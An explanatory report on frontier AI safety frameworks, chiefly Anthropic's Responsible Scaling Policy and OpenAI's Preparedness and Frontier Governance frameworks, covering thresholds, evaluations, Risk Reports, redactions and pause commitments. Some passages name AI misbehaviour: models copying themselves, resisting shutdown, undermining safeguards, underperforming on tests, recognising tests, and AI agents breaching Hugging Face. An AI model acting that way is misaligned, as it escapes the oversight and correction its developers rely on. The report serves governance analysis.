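# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the indicators they commit companies to report

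## What is a frontier AI safety framework, and what counts as an indicator?

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it will identify, assess and reduce the severe risks those models pose. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The risks include an attack with a biological weapon, a crippling cyberattack, and an AI system acting outside anyone's control. Examples of these frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing them voluntarily, and laws in California and the European Union now draw on them.

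### How the frameworks arose

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework on 19 September 2023. Version 1.0 covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, that would not have happened without it, and that are on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each higher level required tighter security and stricter conditions for release, and Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay a release whenever its precautions fell behind its models' capabilities. Because nobody had yet built models that belonged in the upper levels, the company defined only its current level and the next one, and promised to define each further level before it was needed.

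Anthropic credited the idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an outside group, now called METR, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A week after Anthropic's policy came out, the group described what such a policy needs in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wrote that a developer should say which observed capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protections it relies on, how it will test for warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can tell that it is doing any of this. METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry, because development would halt only when tests reveal danger. This depends on accurate tests, and METR conceded that the science was very new and might not produce tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.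 It also wrote that it did not intend these policies to replace regulation, in a paragraph it revised a month later after readers worried that it did.

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described this version as exploratory.

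Four days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists most of the large American developers, along with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. AGORA has archived the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to check how close their models are to those thresholds, and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty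 for missing the date.

By December 2025, four more companies had joined and twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's list of twelve includes ten of the original sixteen companies. The six not listed are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

### From a harm to a published result

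The frameworks differ in vocabulary and strictness, but most follow similar reasoning, starting with a harm the company wants to avoid and ending with something it publishes. The following example uses an invented company, Larkfield, to show the steps.

Larkfield starts with a harm it wants to prevent, which is its next model helping someone shut down the computers of every hospital in a region for weeks.

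It then needs a threat model, which is a plausible account of how that harm could come about and what part the AI would play. Larkfield's security staff reason that a hostile state could already mount such an attack, so the AI would add little there. A small criminal gang might trick one employee into opening an infected file, but it has nobody who can use that computer to take control of the whole network. An AI model could give the gang that ability.

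The missing skill becomes the capability threshold, the level of capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, analyse further or disclose. Larkfield writes: "Starting from one compromised computer, the model can take control of a hospital-sized network without expert help." Google DeepMind derives its thresholds in a similar way. According to Dragan and colleagues, staff trace the paths to severe harm and then look for the minimum capability a model would need to play a role in it.

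A company could instead set a limit on risk itself, such as a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the yearly chance of such an attack. The Seoul text allows either approach. A risk limit is closer to what people care about, but nobody can measure that chance reliably, whereas a test can at least show what a model can do. Some companies use several thresholds for one kind of harm. In the passages of OpenAI's framework that METR reproduces, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, while one at "Critical" needs them even during development.

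The next step is the evaluation, a test used as a proxy for the threshold. Larkfield builds twenty simulated hospital networks and decides beforehand that it will treat the threshold as reached if the model captures five, and that two captures will count as an early warning. The testers use a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, and they give it good tools, because refusals or poor tools would make the model look less capable than it is. In the test, the model captures six networks.

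That result is less certain than it looks. Six may overstate the danger, because the simulated networks have no administrator who might notice something odd, or understate it, because a real gang could try the same hospital forty times. Larkfield also chose the cut-off of five itself.

The company now applies safeguards. It trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a classifier, a separate program that scans requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It gives fuller access only to security firms whose identity it has checked. It also tightens protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards.

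Safeguards also need to be tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scores the twelve published frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It pairs a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk, with a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the mitigations work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold too. Larkfield's risk indicator is the number of captured networks. Its control indicator is how often hired attackers get past the safeguards. Larkfield requires that they succeed in no more than one attempt in a thousand, but they succeed in four.

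Someone at Larkfield then has to decide whether to hold the model back, release it only to the security firms, or accept four in a thousand as good enough after all. Under Larkfield's framework, a committee advises and the chief executive decides. The chief executive delays the release for three weeks, until a repeat test gives one in a thousand. Real frameworks are often vaguer about who decides. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who has the final say, or a veto, over significant actions such as pausing development.

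The last step is disclosure. Larkfield releases the model with a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The card lists the six captured networks, the safeguards and the successful repeat test, but leaves out the failed test.

During the three weeks of delay, Larkfield's engineers were using the model every day to write code. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Internal deployment matters because a stolen or misbehaving model can do damage whether or not customers have access, and because a system card published on release day comes too late to inform anyone during the weeks before. METR considered internal use from the start, so a developer that could not stop its model from helping with bioweapons would have to withhold it even from its own staff.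 Anthropic now also publishes a periodic Risk Report on the overall risk of its models, which is not tied to any single release and can cover models that only its staff use.

### What a company tracks, promises and volunteers

Larkfield tracks much more internally than its system card contains, including the failed safeguard test, a weekly count of blocked requests, and a dashboard showing how much of the company's code the model writes. Its framework commits it to publish only the evaluation result for each threshold when it releases a model. The chief executive then mentions in a blog post that the model now writes 70% of the company's code. Larkfield never committed to publishing that figure, so it doesn't have to update it.

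Publishing a number once does not oblige a company to publish it again, though people often assume it does. If Larkfield omits a promised evaluation result, an outsider can point to the clause it broke. But Larkfield can drop the 70% figure without breaking any commitment, and readers cannot tell whether the figure fell, rose alarmingly or simply stopped interesting the company. Companies also tend to volunteer results that make them look good. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect companies with strong results on research tests to share them for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may be left out or reported selectively.

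Internal tracking can still prompt action inside the company, and the company can show the data to a regulator or an auditor without publishing it. Under the Seoul text, signatories may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would divulge commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. External review goes further, because an outside body with access to non-public material assesses the company's risk analysis.

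How strongly a promise binds a company depends on its wording. "We will publish the result" is a commitment. "We aim to publish" is a goal, which a company can miss without breaking its word; Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it aimed to have its framework fully in place by early 2025. "Developers should publish" is a recommendation to others and doesn't bind the company that writes it. All three can appear in one document, sometimes on one page. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund sort the contents of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite along these lines: the company commits to keeping its existing protections, sets itself non-binding goals in a separate roadmap, and lists some stronger security measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

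Hedged wording can weaken a commitment. xAI says it "may utilize" the thresholds and metrics in its framework. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to significant actions in most of the frameworks they read. Even a plain "we will" in a voluntary policy binds a company mainly through concern for its reputation, unless a law makes the commitment enforceable.

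### AI research automation and oversight

Larkfield's 70% figure concerns AI research automation, the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development. The frameworks offer few measurements of it. Chan and colleagues divide the work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation can range from a researcher asking a model for a few hypotheses to a company handing the whole sequence to teams of AI agents. The share of code written by AI mostly covers the design stage, and is little help in determining whether a person or an AI chose the experiment.

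One worry is that models that improve AI research could lead to better models, which improve it further, and dangerous capabilities might then arrive before the safeguards against them. The other is about oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing what AI systems produce. A manager who approves every change but can't follow any of them has control but lacks understanding.

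Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that the research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen or narrow this gap. AI agents produce more code and experiments than people can comfortably check, and researchers who stop doing the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But AI systems also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor an agent more continuously than any human employee would accept. Being able to oversee the research doesn't guarantee that anyone will. If automation frees ten hours of a researcher's week, the researcher may spend them checking the agents or making the next model more capable.

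### When a description becomes an indicator

Knowing which way the gap is moving requires indicators. An indicator is a quantity or observable event, such as a test score or a count of incidents, that people can track over time and compare with a stated value.

Suppose Larkfield promises to act when its model "substantially accelerates research". That is important, but it is not yet an indicator, because two people with the same logs could disagree about whether it has happened without either making a mistake. They could disagree about whether finishing experiments 30% faster is substantial, whether to compare engineers' speed with last year's or with what it would be today without the model, and whether extra experiments count if they lead nowhere. "The median time from proposal to finished experiment falls to half its 2024 level" would be an indicator, though perhaps not a very good one.

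Another measure is the number of defects per 100 reviewed changes, where a change is one edit to the company's code. In spring, Larkfield's staff review 400 AI-written changes and find defects in 12, a rate of 3 per 100. By autumn, they review 2,000 and find defects in 90, a rate of 4.5. The number of defects would have grown with the volume of code anyway, but the higher rate shows that quality also fell. Anyone with the records can repeat the calculation, and Larkfield could commit in advance to slow down if the rate reaches 5.

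The measure simplifies one that Chan and colleagues propose, in which companies record how severe each defect was, when it was found, and what kind of review the output had received. Such a measure can't be trusted without these details. The date matters because tired reviewers catch fewer defects. If Larkfield counted only the defects its reviewers catch, oversight would seem to improve as it got worse, so it must also count those found after the code is in use. Comparing companies is harder still, because one firm's review may be a quick glance and another's a detailed audit.

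Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model would reach the next safety level if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or if it succeeded at 50% of a listed set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. An outsider could check the second condition from the test results, but the first required judgement. Wording that requires judgement has remained common. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and all scored below 25%. Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" often came with no measurable condition, although the Seoul signatories had agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

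With a good indicator, a company must still choose the value at which it will act. Larkfield chose its limit of 5 defects per 100, just as it chose its five captured networks, and for research automation a company has even less to base the choice on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that a company could faithfully collect all the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose and still not know which value means that the risk has become excessive.

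## What does Anthropic's policy commit it to track and publish?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains very few numbers at which the company must act. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises to publish its own analysis of the risks every few months and sets public goals for improving its safeguards.

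Version 3.4 was the fifth version in under five months and appears to still be in force in December 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing in early November that it was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

The policy centres on a table of four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers AI that helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers AI that replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A third threshold covers AI systems with so much access and responsibility that sabotage by them could raise the odds of a catastrophe. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research, especially AI research. The table has no separate row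 for cyberattacks. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

### When a Risk Report is due, and which models it covers

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The first came out in February 2026. The next report after one dated August 2026 is due by February 2027.

Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this rule in version 3.4 so that writers of a long report would not have to incorporate last-minute changes. A report published on 31 August with a coverage date of 1 August can therefore leave out a model that staff began using on 10 August.

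The report must cover every model that was publicly available on the coverage date. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Any internal model that the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" qualifies automatically. Unusual knowledge of biology does not by itself qualify an internal model, presumably because the danger from such knowledge comes mostly from outside users.

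Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models do, in which case it has 30 days to publish it.

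Those 30 days begin when Anthropic concludes that the risk is significantly greater, which may be long after staff first use the model. If staff start using it on 1 March and Anthropic reaches that conclusion on 20 April, the analysis is due on 20 May, 80 days after first use.

### What a Risk Report contains

Under version 3.4, a Risk Report must set out:

- how Anthropic chose the threats it assesses, and what they are, with the four in the table as a minimum;
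- the results of capability and alignment tests for each model in scope, and any other evidence that Anthropic considered;
- the safeguards in place on the coverage date, and how effective they are;
- the risk that remains from each threat after those safeguards, and whether Anthropic believes a threshold has been crossed;
- an assessment of overall risk, with an explanation of whether the benefits justify it;
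- what has changed since the last report, including lapses in safeguards, missed Roadmap goals, and decisions to use a risky model internally between reports;
- how Anthropic plans to monitor and reduce the risks from then on.

Anthropic has further obligations if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends carrying on partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. It must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

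Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

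The list includes no specific measurement that must appear in every report. Anthropic must publish test results, but it chooses the tests and can replace them from one report to the next, so readers may not be able to track one number over time. When Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, in October 2024, it argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. The policy is stricter about safeguards. Once a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep to the description or report any noteworthy departure from it.

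Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates the result. Its chapter on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", and bases its argument on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Another is that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The chapter also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed the assessment, and the chapter includes that review. Claims like these are valuable because outside experts can argue with them. But a rating such as "somewhat likely" is hard to compare from one report to the next, and is not an indicator by itself.

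### Redactions and external review

Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a Risk Report for reasons that "include but are not limited to" legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Since July, it must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims, but is not required, to give a brief reason.

Anthropic must give the full report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to everyone else with regular clearance. Before version 3.4 of the policy, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the full text. Anthropic says it made the change because some information matters to the risk assessment but is too sensitive to share that widely in a growing company. Employees who receive the full report can object if the public version hides something important.

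External review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if its public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone who reads only that version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can declare a report significantly redacted.

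Anthropic can therefore publish a nearly complete report on its most dangerous model, or a heavily redacted report on a less capable one, without any outside review. However, since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, the Trust has had the power to demand a review of any Risk Report. That review may be private.

The first condition came up in a filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In it, Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The review clause depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, so, read literally, it would not apply to a report that covers only models like Mythos 5.2, even though Anthropic says that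 it has met the threshold as a company.

An organisation that reviews a report must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it. Anthropic may redact material only where the law requires it or where sharing the material would endanger Anthropic's legal rights. Reviewers assess the report's reasoning, say where they disagree, and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information private but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

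### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Alongside its Risk Reports, which describe the present, Anthropic maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of future goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The goals are non-binding, but the company describes them as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". It also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it could not reach it.

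Anthropic's current list of goals dates from 19 October 2026. The company aims to complete a strong majority of a set of security improvements by 1 July 2027. By 1 January 2027, it wants a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human involvement, and central records of all its critical AI development work. It has also promised to publish a policy proposal on embedding independent evaluators in AI companies by 15 December 2026 and, a month later, either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

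Anthropic moves old goals to an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which preserves their original wording. Readers can then compare those goals with what the company later said it had done.

The clearest success is in finding jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method that would find them at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for discovering them. It compared the two on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, 24 combinations in all. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in one, and it took a day or two, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. Anthropic reported this specific result ahead of schedule, but it did the grading itself, and the comparison used only classifiers for biological weapons, while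 the goal also covered those for chemical weapons.

Another goal was a security project to simulate working under extreme precautions, including physical ones. Anthropic moved the deadline for the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for other security work. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the substance but had not focused on the physical controls.

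Anthropic's alignment goal was to check systematically, by 1 October, that Claude's training and behaviour match its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. It did much of this, but tested its alignment arguments less thoroughly than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. On 19 October it retired the goal while it reflects on which alignment goals work best. Alignment is now the only one of the four areas without a dated goal, although Anthropic still plans to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

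Anthropic disclosed all of these shortfalls itself, which counts in the Roadmap's favour. None of them had any consequence beyond the disclosure.

### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic introduced the Roadmap and the Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026, and removed the policy's best-known commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 committed Anthropic only to certain measures of its own. The stronger safeguards for each threshold became industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

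What remains of the pause depends on competitors. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

- It has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
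- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay anything.

Neither commitment to delay applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy with this case in mind. It argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer pauses while others continue, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. When it made this argument, Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen.

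Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced the change, gives further reasons. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its tests left it unsure whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. Governments also moved slowly. A single company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards that higher levels would need, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this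 would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

Critics see a broken promise. Anthropic withdrew its 2023 pledge as its models neared the levels where keeping it might have been expensive. The timing looks bad. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds for AI research. (Crossing that one would have required a written case on misalignment risk, and Anthropic had already begun publishing such reports.)

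In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to what replaced the pledge. He finds almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, even if Anthropic honours the new text in full, because the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as a good argument. He does think some parts matter: the Risk Reports, the Roadmap, and the points at which senior people and the Trust can block a major advance.

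One reply is that the promise was never unconditional, since earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic revise it and warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is true, but readers could easily have thought that Anthropic had bound itself. Williams and Freund reply more convincingly that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. They still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they note that the new reports rely largely on self-reporting.

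How much the rewrite changed depends on whether Anthropic would have stopped under the old policy with a reckless competitor a few months behind. If so, the rewrite removed the policy's most important clause. Otherwise, it removed only a false reassurance. People outside the company can't know which is true, and people inside may not know either.

Anthropic also points out that it can still pause without being obliged to, and it has since done so. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it also postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The company said no incident had forced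 the decision. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also decide when to end it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The old pledge was meant to require this of Anthropic, and Amodei now wants legislation to require it of every company.

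### Which duties could an outsider check?

Most of the duties combine something that an outsider could verify with something that Anthropic decides.

| Duty | What an outsider could check | What Anthropic decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Publication dates | Which internal models are risky enough to include |
| Coverage date at most 30 days before publication | The gap between the two dates | Whether to mention later events |
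| Analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days | Little, unless Anthropic says when it reached its conclusion | Whether the risk is significantly greater, and when it concludes this |
| Disclosure of each redaction | The redactions it discloses and any reasons it gives | What to remove |
| Unredacted report for at least 200 employees | Nothing directly | Which employees receive it |
| Compulsory external review | Whether a public review appears | Whether a model is highly capable and the report significantly redacted |
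| Roadmap goals | Target dates, logged changes and original wording | Whether it met a goal, and whether to retire it |
| Delays that depend on competitors | A delay, if Anthropic announces it | Whether its evidence about competitors is strong enough |
| Publication of policy changes | Effective dates and the changelog | What to propose, with the board's approval |

Only insiders can check whether Anthropic meets some of its duties. Staff could find out whether 200 colleagues have the full report, and the board knows whether it receives its quarterly update on suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. The check does not cover whether its decisions were good, and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the findings.

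A fixed deadline makes even a trivial lapse visible. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month limit, and it then extended the limit to six months. But if Anthropic recognised three weeks late that an internal model was dangerous, it would miss no deadline, because the 30 days start only when it recognises the danger. Such a delay is a real possibility, since UA.News reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not always notice promptly when its model development sped up, and that it may fail to notice in time again.

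## What do OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers commit to report?

OpenAI tests for many of the same dangers as Anthropic, but its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), ties public reporting to major releases and sets no deadline. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, appears to still be in force in December 2026, although OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

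### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI watches three kinds of capability most closely, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement means the ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself.

A danger must meet five conditions to become a Tracked Category. There must be a plausible route from AI to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with older tools, such as those of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

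Because of these conditions, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in 2025 and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, the Research Categories. The second list also includes models that act alone for long periods, copy themselves and resist shutdown, undermine their safeguards, or deliberately do badly in tests. OpenAI promises to study these dangers and to share summaries of its findings "where feasible", but sets no capability thresholds for them.

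Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. At High, a model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. At Critical, it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical. It also promises to halt work at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

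OpenAI's requirements at High differ by category. For cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against a misaligned model before its own staff can use the model on a large scale. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement is tighter security, even though its own researchers would be the main users of such a model.

#### Who decides, and on what evidence

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, using good tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its decision. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold,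 or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without waiting for the group's advice, which OpenAI describes as the group not having the ability to "filibuster". The main check on the chief executive is the board, which can reverse decisions and has a committee that can review them and demand reports.

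#### What reaches the public

OpenAI does not promise to publish the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report. For "major deployments", it promises to publish:

- the scope of its testing;
- its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category;
- its reasons for deploying the model, and any other information that was decisive;
- information about its safeguards, if the model is beyond a High threshold.

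In practice, OpenAI publishes most of this in a system card. It may redact or summarise material "where necessary", for example to protect safety or intellectual property, and does not promise to mark what it has removed.

OpenAI's framework does not define "major deployment", and this matters most for internal models. Its testing rules cover significant AI agents that only OpenAI staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. The Safety Advisory Group would receive a Capabilities Report on such an agent, and employees could ask for a summary. The public would receive information only if OpenAI counted internal use as a major deployment.

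If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that the sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about the level of assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is a good one, because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but has no figure or test for what is sufficient. An outsider who reads the published results therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met its own standard.

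### Has OpenAI published its rewrite?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework. The rewrite followed two events in the summer of 2026, which the company described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its AI agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model called Astra might reach Critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite the same day and said that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) added that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

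OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which linked to the 2025 framework, announced on 1 September that Astra had met the Critical threshold. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and the newest posts on its *Safety* page on 10 November did not include such a framework. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections at each stage of a model's life, from sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research to close monitoring during internal use.

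The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and Astra reached Critical before the update. OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a commitment, so it did not strictly break its word. But the 2025 framework describes safeguards only for High models and leaves those for Critical models to be specified later. OpenAI set out its safeguards for Astra in the post that announced the designation, so outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

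### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new policy covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but the new policy covers it again as manipulation. OpenAI has not yet defined any levels for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

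The two frameworks define severe harm very differently. The newer one sets a lower bar, which includes any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But its capability thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons are nearly the same, since Tier 2 and Tier 3 repeat the older framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word. A model could conceivably help someone cause severe harm, such as killing a hundred people, without reaching Tier 2.

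OpenAI must write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model the policy covers, and it publishes details of its assessments in a system card or similar document at launch. Every six months, it must decide whether to update the report on its most capable models. It doesn't have to update the report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI can therefore pass the six-month mark without publishing anything, whereas Anthropic allows no more than six months between its Risk Reports.

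The policy applies to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An internal model that speeds up research while staying under control could therefore fall outside it.

Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also investigates each safety incident and reports it to the authorities if the law requires. It does not promise to tell the public, but sometimes does. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in September that the company had disclosed six more incidents and was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

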